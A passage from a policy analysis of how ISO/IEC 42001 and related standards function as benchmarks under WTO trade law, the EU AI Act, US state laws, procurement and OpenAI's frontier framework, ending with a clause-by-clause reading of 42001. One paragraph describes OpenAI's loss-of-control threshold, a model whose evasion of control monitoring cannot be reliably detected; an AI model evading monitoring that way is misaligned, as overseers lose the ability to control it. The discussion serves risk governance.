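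International standards have much less weight under this article. To win under Article VI:5, a complainant must show that a requirement undermines a commitment to open a services market, and that nobody could reasonably have expected the requirement when the government made that commitment. The requirement must also fail one of the article's criteria, for example by being more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. In judging the claim, a panel must take account of relevant international standards "applied by that Member".

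A government that follows a standard can therefore cite it in its defence. But a government does not break Article VI by ignoring a standard, whereas the EC lost the sardines case for doing so.

| | TBT Agreement | GATS Article VI:5 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Goods | Services sectors that the government has agreed to open |
| Must a government use a relevant international standard? | Yes, as a basis, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate | No |
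| What does a government gain by following one? | A presumption that its rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade | The panel takes the standard into account |

Many governments have not opened their computer services sector either. Of the 141 schedules of commitments the WTO counted, 84 included computer services and only 53 covered the whole sector.

Other parts of GATS can be stricter. Under Article XVI, a government that has opened a sector cannot limit the number of suppliers unless its schedule allows this. Sekine argues that the AI Act could breach this rule by keeping some AI services off the EU market. The EU would then have to show that its restrictions were necessary for an aim such as protecting human life or public order. A panel would judge necessity much as it does under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, partly by comparing the law with less restrictive alternatives. Sekine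 concludes that the EU could justify the Act.

A complainant could also use an ISO standard by proposing certification to ISO/IEC 42001 as the less restrictive alternative. The government could reply that certification would reduce the risk less than its own rule does, and the panel would have to compare the two on the evidence.

Since February 2024, 72 governments, which account for 92.5 percent of world services trade, have had further WTO commitments on how they regulate services. They have agreed to publish draft rules on licensing, qualifications and technical standards, and to consider comments. This gives foreign AI companies a chance to object early, but it does not require governments to use ISO standards as benchmarks.

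### Is a duty on the developer a product rule?

Even if a panel treated a frontier model as a good, the complainant would still have to show that the law was a technical regulation. Under the Appellate Body's test, the law must apply to an identifiable product, lay down one or more of its characteristics, and be mandatory. A ban on selling models that can give expert help with nerve agents would probably meet this test, because it specifies what the product must not be able to do. It is less clear whether the test would cover a law requiring developers to assign safety duties to managers, keep records of risks and audit themselves every year.

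Soprana, in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024), argues that the AI Act meets all three conditions, because it applies to products that use AI, sets characteristics according to their risk, and is mandatory. The palm oil ruling gives this argument some support, because the panel accepted that being "renewable" could be a characteristic of a biofuel, even though the label depends partly on where and how farmers grew the crop. A panel might similarly treat an acceptable level of risk as a characteristic of a model.

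Another argument rests on the words "related processes and production methods". Developers shape a model's behaviour during training, so a duty to test and correct the model at that stage is arguably a rule about how they make the product. A rule on how a factory welds gas tanks is similar, because the welding affects whether the tanks leak.

The main argument against applying that weight to rules on AI comes from EC–Seal Products (2014). The EU had banned most seal products, with exceptions that included one for hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. The Appellate Body found that conditions about who hunted the seal, and why, did not lay down characteristics of the product. It also said that a production method counts as related to a product's characteristics only if it has a sufficient connection to them. It did not decide whether the EU's conditions had such a connection, so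 the case does not settle the question for AI.

Many management duties are only loosely connected to the model. Two developers could have identical committees, training courses and audits, yet release models with very different abilities. Sekine observes that the AI Act asks companies to build risk management systems, which they can largely design themselves, and does not focus on a fixed level of protection. Rules on models that a company uses only internally fit even less well, because the company may never sell those models.

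The Appellate Body has said that panels should examine a measure as a whole, so the TBT Agreement could cover management duties that are part of a law that also sets product requirements. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are therefore a fairly strong candidate for coverage. California's SB 53 is a weaker one, since it mostly requires developers to publish their policies and report to the state.

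### Could 42001 or 23894 be a relevant standard?

The standards face the same difficulty, because the TBT Agreement also defines a standard in terms of products or related processes and production methods, while ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 address organisations. If a panel decided that organisational duties were production methods, this would help bring both the law and the standards within the agreement. Otherwise, the standards would have no weight under Articles 2.4 and 2.5, however well they matched the law.

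The palm oil case again favours the broader reading. The ISO standards that the panel accepted included methods for assessing environmental effects over a product's life, so a standard doesn't have to specify a product's physical features. But people learn something about a fuel when they use a standard method to calculate its emissions, whereas a company can have a certified management system without anyone measuring what its model can do.

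A law about how a developer manages risk matches 42001 more closely than a law that limits what a model may be able to do, but it is less clearly a technical regulation. The standard would be most useful as a benchmark in a dispute over a law that makes risk management a condition of selling a product, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems.

Even then, the other conditions of Articles 2.4 and 2.5 would apply. Neither a complainant nor a government could succeed just by pointing out that the law and the standard both deal with AI risk.

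### Can a government rely on national security?

National security is one of the aims that Article 2.2 names, so a law against AI-assisted weapons could qualify for the presumption if it met the other conditions. According to *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* (2021), governments have already cited national security when notifying the WTO of product rules for 5G networks and drones. Some notifications about 3D printers concerned people using them to make weapons, more than the safety of the printers themselves, which is similar to the worry about dangerous capabilities in AI models.

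A government could also invoke a security exception to excuse a breach of the rules. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on goods, lets members take action they consider necessary to protect essential security interests in certain circumstances, including a war or "other emergency in international relations". Lawyers disagree about whether this exception extends to the TBT Agreement. Article XXI refers to "this Agreement", meaning the GATT, and the TBT Agreement contains no equivalent article, but its preamble says that no country should be prevented from protecting its essential security interests.

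The United States and WTO panels also disagree about who decides whether the exception applies. The United States says each government decides for itself, but the panel in Russia–Traffic in Transit (2019) held that it could check whether an emergency existed. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state, and said political or economic differences were not enough. A later panel, in a case about American origin labels on goods from Hong Kong, said an emergency need not concern only defence or military interests. It still ruled against the United States, and WTO members had not adopted its report when Sekine wrote.

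GATS has a similar exception. Sekine doubts that its emergency clause could justify the AI Act in peacetime, but thinks the clauses on supplying military establishments and on duties under the United Nations Charter might. Most laws on frontier AI would also be hard to justify under the emergency clause, because they deal with a standing risk. A temporary ban after an AI-assisted attack would be easier to justify. For an ordinary safety law, Article 2.2 is more useful, since the government only needs a legitimate aim and a rule that is no stricter than necessary.

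### What happens if a government loses?

The Appellate Body has heard no new appeals since December 2019, but the losing side can still file one, which trade lawyers call "appealing into the void". Because nobody can hear the appeal, members cannot adopt the panel's report, and the ruling does not become binding.

In 2020, the EU and other WTO members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), in which arbitrators hear appeals between participants. China, Japan and the United Kingdom take part, but the United States does not. The EU and China could therefore get a final ruling on an AI law. Several leading AI developers are based in the United States, but in a dispute between it and the EU, the loser could block the result by appealing. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing in advance to use arbitration or not to appeal.

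This weakens the legal threat behind Article 2.4, but formal disputes were always a small part of how the TBT Agreement works. From 1995 to about 2024, the WTO counted around 56,000 notified measures, 830 trade concerns and only 11 adjudicated disputes. Members raise trade concerns in the TBT Committee to question another member's rule, and they can ask why a draft departs from an international standard. The answer may matter to them even if nobody plans to litigate.

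### What have governments done about AI so far?

According to the Secretariat's report, no member had brought a dispute over an AI measure to the WTO by 2024. But members have notified AI rules to the TBT Committee. The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021. Kenya notified a code of practice for AI applications in April 2024, which was the first AI-specific notification from a developing country.

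Many more notifications concern other digital products. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, estimated that members had notified about 500 such measures by July 2024, on subjects including drones, connected devices and medical software. They had also raised 51 trade concerns about digital products. These numbers are approximate because Azevedo sorted the results of a keyword search by hand.

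Notification is some evidence that governments think the TBT Agreement covers AI rules, but it is weak evidence. A government that is unsure has good reason to notify anyway, because an unnecessary notification does it little harm, while failing to notify could put it in breach.

China raised a trade concern about the AI Act in March 2022, and the committee discussed it until June 2023. China thought the Act's definition of an AI system was too broad, and asked the EU to remove the authorities' power to see source code. It later questioned the conformity assessment procedures and the size of the penalties. The EU replied that authorities would need to give reasons before seeing source code, and that its definition drew on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries.

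In Azevedo's account, neither side relied on an ISO or IEC standard. The two sides could not have cited the published version of 42001, which came out six months after the discussions ended. The dispute also shows little about catastrophic risk, because the draft the EU had notified did not yet contain the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* gives a much higher count of 80 trade concerns focused on AI, according to eTrade for all, a development partnership's website. The 80 probably include concerns about related goods and technologies, not just complaints about AI laws.

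### What has the WTO said about AI standards?

ISO presented 42001 to the TBT Committee in June 2024 as the first standard for AI management systems. In *Trading with Intelligence*, the Secretariat wrote that international standards could give governments a common benchmark for AI rules. It also reported doubts about whether countries could agree on standards that involve ethical values. Some experts expect terms and definitions to be easier to agree on.

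The committee has continued to discuss the subject. The WTO's *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025) reports that in October 2025 it prepared a November session on critical and emerging technologies. An account of its 2025 annual review in Business and Maritime West Africa lists AI and semiconductors among the topics of that year's sessions. These discussions give 42001 no special status. As Azevedo points out, the TBT Agreement has no list of approved standards bodies, unlike the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. A panel would have to decide case by case whether a standard qualified.

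### Do other trade agreements fill the gap?

Azevedo found five trade agreements with specific provisions on AI as of October 2024. One is the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. Its members agree to try to promote frameworks for the safe and responsible use of AI and, in doing so, to try to consider internationally recognised principles or guidelines. ISO and IEC guidance could plausibly count as such guidelines, but the members have not promised to follow it.

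The United Kingdom's trade agreement with New Zealand addresses standards more directly. In it, the two governments recognise the importance of approaches based on risk or outcomes that take account of "industry-led standards and risk management best practices". This wording fits ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, and it applies to emerging technologies in general, so a government would not first have to show that an AI model counts as a good. The United Kingdom's digital agreement with Singapore also provides for cooperation on technical standards for AI.

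These clauses mostly encourage cooperation. They could help a government explain why it chose an ISO standard, but they do not create a presumption in its favour or require it to justify a stricter rule.

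## How else do these standards become benchmarks?

Few companies will face a trade dispute over their AI models, but all of them deal with regulators and customers, and the largest developers also publish safety policies. A law, contract or safety policy can require a company to follow an SC 42 standard, reward it for doing so, or just mention the standard. The EU has an elaborate system of rewards for following standards, but it limits these to European standards and has not extended any to ISO/IEC 42001.

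### How the EU rewards companies that follow a standard

The AI Act imposes most of its detailed product rules on high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. It requires providers of these systems to achieve outcomes such as effective human oversight, but leaves much of the practical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Two of these bodies, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to cover ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management.

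Under Article 40 of the Act, if a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who would have to show that the system does not comply. The standard remains voluntary, and a company can meet the law in another way, but it then has to show that its system complies.

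A published standard triggers the presumption only after the Commission has checked it against the Act, found it satisfactory, and listed it in the Official Journal of the European Union. An annex to the standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements, and a company gets no presumption for a requirement that the annex leaves out.

The word "presumption" appears in both WTO and EU law, but the two rules help different parties:

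| | WTO presumption (TBT Article 2.5) | EU presumption (AI Act Article 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | A government defending its regulation | A company defending its AI system |
| What is the benefit? | The regulation counts as no unnecessary obstacle to trade | The system counts as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers |
| Which standards qualify? | Relevant international standards; a panel decides case by case | Harmonised European standards that the Commission has listed in the Official Journal |
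| Who has to rebut it? | The complaining government | Public authorities |

An ISO or IEC standard could therefore help a government at the WTO while giving a company no presumption of conformity in the EU. European bodies can close this gap by adopting an international standard in full, which agreements between CEN and ISO allow. JTC 21 is doing this with some SC 42 documents, according to its draft standard *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025). They include ISO/IEC 24970 on logging and ISO/IEC 23282 on evaluating systems that process language. Both supply methods for the main European standards, and the draft warns that not every supporting document of this kind will carry a presumption.

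### Why Europe did not simply adopt 42001 and 23894

The Commission says that European standards bodies prefer international standards where these fit the law. It decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit, because the standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system the AI Act requires. It therefore asked for a new standard.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, gave a fuller explanation in 2024. According to its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, international work on AI tends to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses it, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. For example, a bank whose software wrongly rejects a few hundred loan applicants may lose very little money, even though the harm to the applicants is serious.

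The JRC also objected that international standards mostly cover how an organisation runs itself, and wanted European ones to cover the product throughout its life. It pointed out that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so it cannot give one in its current form.

The first of these objections is somewhat overstated if applied to 42001 as a whole. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, notes that 42001 also calls for an impact assessment when a system could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. But an organisation could carry out that assessment and still have no evidence that its product meets a specific legal requirement. Dhiman's comparison supports the JRC on this point, since it shows that 42001 governs an organisation's processes, while what counts as unacceptable risk depends on the law,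 a contract or the context.

The European bodies still borrowed from ISO. Their 2025 draft on quality management takes many definitions from ISO documents, adapts at least one passage of 42001, and includes a table matching its clauses to 42001's. The table shows no counterpart for the draft's section on regulatory compliance strategy or its clause on operation and control, which includes monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. It compares only main clauses, so 42001's detailed controls may address some of these subjects. The draft also redefines "quality" as meeting regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, includes customers' expectations.

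CEN and CENELEC differ more from ISO and IEC in how they treat risk. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft that CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including deliberate misuse, and to set objective criteria for the risk they will accept, but it does not say how much risk is acceptable.

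This approach comes closer to meeting the second of the five tests, on thresholds, than a recommendation to manage risk well would, because a provider has to write down its criteria and judge the remaining risk against them. But the process starts from the system's intended purpose, which works better for a tool that screens job applicants than for a frontier model that millions of people use for different things. The criteria also concern risk in general, so the draft's scope doesn't require a provider to define any dangerous capability in advance.

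### How far the European standards have got

CEN and CENELEC published the quality management standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard supporting the AI Act and links it especially to Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the listing in the Official Journal five days later.

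A provider can therefore now earn a presumption for its quality management, but not yet for its risk management. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 still in development, including the risk management standard. This gap also limits EN 18286, because Article 17 requires the quality system to include a risk management system. The standard's 2025 draft offered a presumption on that point only to providers whose risk management complied with Article 9 of the Act.

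JTC 21 has been slower than the Commission hoped. The JRC wrote in 2024 that members had struggled to agree even on what some standards should cover. CEN and CENELEC then decided to let certain drafts skip the final vote if national members supported them at the comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says the committee will address comments from that stage in the next edition. So a serious objection could go unanswered in the first edition that companies use.

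The EU also gave everyone more time in July, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. According to Dhiman, the rules now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Outsiders have questioned who gets to shape these standards. Correspondence published by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, shows that a complaint to her followed earlier questions to the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) shows that she took up the matter on 27 November 2026. Standards that shift the burden of proof have a legal effect, so the public has a stronger interest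 in how committees write them than it would if they were purely private advice.

### Frontier models have no harmonised standard

All this work concerns high-risk systems. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties that matter most for catastrophic risk, and the JRC confirmed that the Commission's 2023 request excluded them. A frontier model can still come under the standards as a component of a high-risk system. If a company builds a hiring tool on one, the tool must meet the high-risk requirements, but the assessment would focus on risks from the tool rather than on whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

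Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the Commission could also request standards that cover the duties on general-purpose models (ai-act-law.eu's online copy, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). But MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying such standards so it can test the Code of Practice first.

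The Code is therefore the EU's main benchmark for frontier developers. It is a weaker legal tool than a harmonised standard, because following it does not shift the burden of proof to the authorities. Neither 42001 nor EN 18286 would give a frontier developer a presumption of conformity with its systemic-risk duties. If the Commission eventually requests a standard for these models, European bodies could adopt an international text, but only if one exists that covers what the Act requires.

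### What American state laws do with standards

California's SB 53 takes a lighter approach. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice. The law does not name 42001 or require developers to conform to any particular standard, and a developer that follows one is not presumed to have complied with the law.

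The duty still has some effect because a developer has to comply with the framework it publishes. The state could enforce a promise to meet ISO/IEC 42001, but a vague sentence about drawing on international standards would not commit the developer to much. Under SB 53, the developer therefore decides how far an ISO standard becomes a benchmark for its own conduct.

Colorado went further in its original AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205. Dhiman reports that the law recognised both 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework as a basis for an affirmative defence. The framework is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. An affirmative defence lets a company escape liability by proving particular facts, so following 42001 could have helped a company defeat a legal claim. Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026.

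The Colorado law dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Good records, clear responsibilities and regular reviews plausibly help a company find and correct that kind of harm. Giving a frontier developer the same defence after a catastrophe would be a much bigger step, because 42001 would then have to be a fair measure of whether the developer had taken adequate care to prevent it. A legislature could limit the defence to companies that had also tested for dangerous capabilities.

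NIST's framework competes with 42001 as a benchmark in the United States. Dhiman writes that companies are increasingly expected to follow it, both by federal agencies and in procurement, even though it is voluntary and offers no certification. Companies can use both, and NIST has published a document that maps its framework to 42001.

### How buyers can make a standard compulsory

Procurement can turn a voluntary standard into a requirement without any new law. A health service, for example, can accept bids only from suppliers with a 42001 certificate. If it gives certified bidders extra points instead, the certificate is an advantage but not a requirement. Private companies can do the same with their own suppliers.

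The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses around the world, wants governments to do more of this. Its *AI governance and standards* (2025) recommends that they put widely supported AI standards into public tenders and avoid technical requirements unique to one government. It names 42001, 23894 and 42005 (SC 42's guidance on impact assessment) as standards that buyers and lawmakers can refer to. The paper does not show how many public buyers have followed this advice.

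Buyers are also poorly placed to police catastrophic risk. A health service checks whether a system is reliable, secure and fair to patients because it is harmed if the system fails in these ways, but most victims of a biological attack would never have bought anything from the developer. Buyers can also check only the systems offered to them, so procurement gives them little influence over models that the developer keeps for internal use. A very large customer, such as a defence ministry, could demand evidence on these points, but it would have to write its own requirements if the standard did not include them.

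### What OpenAI takes from 42001

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to serve both as its framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. The company says that emerging standards, "including ISO 42001", inform its approach to frontier risk, along with NIST's framework and frontier safety laws. It also credits industry practice and METR's proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies, an early form of frontier safety framework.

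In that passage, OpenAI says only that 42001 "informs" its approach and does not promise to conform to the standard. Its language is firmer on information security, where it describes a programme "aligned with" ISO 27001 and three related ISO standards and supported by SOC 2 evaluations, which are outside audits of a company's controls.

The parts of the framework that deal most directly with catastrophe draw more on other sources. OpenAI's definition of severe harm uses the casualty and damage figures in SB 53. The framework's four risk categories match the Code's four, and its description of loss of control closely follows the Code's wording.

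OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for three of the four categories. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical threats if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. It reaches the third tier for loss of control if it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and monitoring can't reliably detect whether it is evading control. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. If the remaining risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

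These tiers also have limits. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, and its loss-of-control tiers too, except those for AI that improves itself. Its process applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones. But the tiers address questions from the five tests, and a reader can see where many of the answers came from. The influence of 42001 is harder to trace. It may have shaped how OpenAI assigns responsibility and reviews its procedures. That would be worthwhile, but it would not make the standard a benchmark for dangerous capabilities.

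### The case for using the same standards everywhere

ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, jointly argued for international AI standards at a summit in Seoul on 2 December 2025. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) reports that the three bodies want AI standards to support "regulatory alignment" and help systems work together across borders. They committed to considering the social as well as the technical side of AI, learning more about how standards relate to human rights, involving a wider range of people, and helping more countries and companies build expertise.

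The Seoul Statement does not oblige governments to use any standard. Its four commitments could still improve the standards, since people from outside the industry may notice harms that engineers and compliance staff miss. But none of the commitments specifically concerns dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

The ICC makes the economic argument in more detail. When each government writes its own technical rules, a company has to understand them all and document that it complies with each. This costs small companies the most relative to their size, and may keep them out of foreign markets. A shared standard lets a company do much of the work once, even where national laws differ. The ICC therefore wants regional standards to be compatible with those of ISO and IEC, and identical where possible. It lists the EU's request for its own AI standards as a possible source of fragmentation.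 It also suggests governments could accept conformity with a standard as meeting a legal requirement.

Much of the ICC's argument is persuasive. Two governments gain little safety from asking for the same test report in different formats, and common definitions would make it easier for them to share evidence about a dangerous model. The ICC represents companies that would save money from convergence, but the savings would still be real. The ICC also accepts that standards can't replace governments and are often developed slowly compared with AI.

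The argument is weaker in the EU's case. If the JRC was right that the objectives differ, a company that followed 42001 would not have done the same work as one that met the Act, and treating the two as equivalent would save money partly by skipping some of the work. The ICC would reply that Europe could have pressed for changes to the international standard. But countries that do not share the EU's law would have to agree to those changes, and European companies would have to wait for a text they could use.

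The savings are also smaller for frontier AI than one would expect from the general argument. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and they have the staff to deal with several regulators. OpenAI could already use one framework for California and the EU because the two sets of rules have similar requirements. Governments can get some of the benefits of convergence by making their laws similar, even before an international standard covers the subject.

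## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require, and what does a certificate show?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set a policy on AI, assess and treat its risks, keep records and correct its mistakes. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt it, so it leaves most of the substance to the organisation. ISO and IEC sell the text, but the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) is an identical national edition that anyone can read online. The European body CEN approved the text of ISO/IEC (2023) unchanged as a European Standard in March 2026, but that did not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

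The requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10. Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for managing risk, and Annex B offers guidance on applying them. Annex C suggests objectives and sources of risk.

To see how much these parts would require of a frontier developer, suppose a company wants to conform to 42001 and plans to release a new model in six weeks. A biologist on its staff suspects that the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody has tested this.

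### Clauses 4 and 5: scope, policy and responsibility

Under Clause 4, the developer must identify the issues that affect its AI management system, consider the intended purpose of its AI systems, and decide whose expectations it will address. It must then take these issues and expectations into account when it sets and documents the boundaries of the management system. No rule specifies which models or departments to include, so the developer could cover its commercial service and leave out its research group. If the new model is still with the research group, the remaining clauses might not apply to it yet.

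Under Clause 4, every organisation "shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue". A hospital with a scheduling tool can presumably answer no and do nothing further. This weakens the objection that a general standard can't mention specific large-scale hazards, because a similar sentence about catastrophic misuse, which the standard lacks, would add just as little work for most organisations.

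Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy, commit to meeting applicable requirements, provide resources and assign responsibilities. Someone must be responsible for reporting to top management on how well the AI management system performs. The developer decides what the policy contains, and the policy does not have to give anyone the authority to block a release. Clause 5 also does not require the developer to test its model for biological capabilities.

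### Clause 6: risk criteria, treatment and impact

Clause 6 contains most of what matters for the example. The developer must establish criteria that help it distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It must then identify risks, analyse their consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, estimate their likelihood where applicable, and compare the results with its criteria. (ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on the method.)

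The developer writes its own criteria. It could decide that any substantial help with a biological weapon is unacceptable, or that a risk is unacceptable only if it is both severe and likely. Under the second rule, it could find the model's risk acceptable, since it may judge an attack very unlikely. The clause also directs the developer to look for risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives. A developer with a public safety objective would have a clear reason to investigate the biologist's suspicion, while one whose objectives concern accuracy and customer satisfaction would have less reason to.

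After assessing the risks, the developer chooses how to treat them and which controls it needs. It must compare its choices with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked any necessary controls. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The developer may leave out a control if its own risk assessment found it unnecessary, so a poor assessment can justify having too few controls.

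Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains. The clause sets no limit on how much risk they can accept, and it does not explicitly forbid them from accepting risk that exceeds the company's own criteria. An auditor would probably question such a decision, but the company could respond by changing the criteria.

This freedom to accept risks is reasonable for many users of AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an article by the audit firm Schellman, describes how StackAware, a certified company that relied on OpenAI's services, accepted the risk that a fault there could expose its data to OpenAI's other customers. StackAware lacked the bargaining power to get a separate system. Clause 6 gives a frontier developer the same freedom, even for a risk such as a biological attack, where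 people outside the company would bear most of the harm.

The strongest requirement for the example is the impact assessment in Clause 6.1.4. The developer must determine the potential consequences of a system's "deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse" for individuals, groups and societies. The clause does not limit this duty to systems with high potential impact, although Dhiman describes it that way. The developer must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment, but it need not publish them.

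A conscientious developer reading Clause 6 would find it hard to ignore biological weapons, because people have discussed this misuse of AI for years and the company's own biologist has raised it. But the developer could satisfy the wording with a paragraph that describes the danger, calls it unlikely and cites no experiment. The clause more clearly requires the company to consider the consequences of misuse than to find out whether the model can help with it.

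### Clauses 7 to 10: doing the work and correcting it

Clause 7 requires competent staff, adequate resources and controlled documents. The developer decides what competence it needs, so it could hire virologists to examine the model or conclude that its engineers are enough. It also decides what to communicate about its AI management system, when and to whom.

Clause 8 requires the developer to carry out its plans. It must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes occur, which would presumably include the development of a much more capable model. It must also verify that its risk treatments are effective. For example, if it chose a filter that blocks dangerous questions about pathogens, it would have to check that the filter works.

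In the example, this is the closest the main clauses come to requiring a test. The developer must do the check only if it has already identified the risk and chosen to treat it, and the check covers the filter, not what the model could do without it. If the filter fails, the developer must review the treatment and update its plan, but it does not have to withdraw the model in the meantime.

Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and regular reviews by top management. The developer chooses what to measure and how, as long as its methods give valid results. The internal auditors must be objective and impartial, but they can be employees.

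Under Clause 10, a developer that fails to meet a requirement, which the standard calls a nonconformity, must correct the failure, consider its causes and check whether similar failures could happen elsewhere. This can also apply to rules that the developer writes for itself. If its management system requires every model to pass a biological evaluation before going on sale, selling a model that hadn't passed would be a nonconformity. Without that rule, the same sale might not breach any requirement in Clauses 4 to 10.

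OpenAI keeps its general risk criteria separate from its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes an enterprise risk framework that sorts risks into those the company can accept, must reduce or can't accept. Clause 6 would require something like this framework. Under the separate thresholds, a model that reaches the highest one needs sufficient safeguards before further development. OpenAI could drop these thresholds and still have criteria that satisfy the clause.

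### The 38 controls in Annex A

Annex A groups its controls under nine headings. The last column of the table shows how each group could help in the example if the developer chose to use it that way.

| Group | Controls | Main subjects | Possible use in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Writing and reviewing an AI policy | Ban releases that would help people make weapons |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Responsibilities, reporting of concerns | Give the biologist a way to raise the suspicion |
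| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing and staff | Show whether anyone on the project understands the danger |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Effects on individuals and societies | Describe how an attacker might use the model |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Design, testing, deployment, monitoring, logs | Set biological tests and conditions for release |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Acquisition, quality, origin and preparation of data | Record whether the training data included dangerous biology |
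| A.8 Information | 4 | Information for users, incidents, reporting duties | Plan what to tell users after an incident |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Responsible and intended use | Restrict requests about dangerous pathogens |
| A.10 Third parties | 3 | Suppliers, partners and customers | Agree who screens users when another company sells access |

The controls are worded as mandatory, but an organisation does not have to use them all. It can also design its own, so a developer could add one that requires biological testing.

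Two of the life cycle controls could together create a real barrier to release. Control A.6.2.4 requires the developer to define and document measures for verification and validation, which broadly means checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose, and to specify criteria for using those measures. Control A.6.2.5 requires it to write a deployment plan and ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". If the developer made a satisfactory biological evaluation one of those requirements, it would need one before deployment.

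But the company decides what is appropriate. It could check only that the model answers customers accurately, runs fast enough and refuses a sample of offensive requests. Those checks would probably satisfy the wording of both controls if the risk assessment had not identified any more serious risks.

Under control A.3.3, the company needs a process for reporting concerns about its role with an AI system. Annex B recommends that the process allow anonymous reports, protect people from reprisals and give qualified staff the power to investigate. With such a process, the biologist would have a way to be heard even if a manager wanted to meet the release date.

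### The guidance in Annex B and the risks in Annex C

Annex B uses "should" almost throughout, although ISO and IEC label it "normative", a term that usually indicates a binding part of a standard. Clause 6 requires organisations only to consider the annex's guidance, and they do not have to justify leaving it out.

Some of that guidance fits the example well. In a passage on societal impacts, the annex recommends analysing how people could misuse AI systems, and it lists national security and public health among the areas AI might affect. Its examples of harm are election interference, deepfakes, biased criminal justice, unfair access to loans and accidents with self-driving cars, and it does not mention weapons.

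The annex also recommends that organisations set release criteria and plan how to evaluate a system for risks to individuals and societies. If a system cannot meet its evaluation criteria, the organisation should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies" in the system's intended use or performance requirements. The developer is therefore free to cancel the release, narrow the permitted uses or change what it expects of the system. A frontier safety framework would be weak if it allowed such a broad choice after a system failed an evaluation for biological risk.

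Annex C names seven sources of risk:

- complex environments
- lack of transparency and explainability
- the level of automation
- machine learning, including poor or poisoned data
- faulty hardware
- problems in the system's life cycle
- immature technology, or complacency about mature technology

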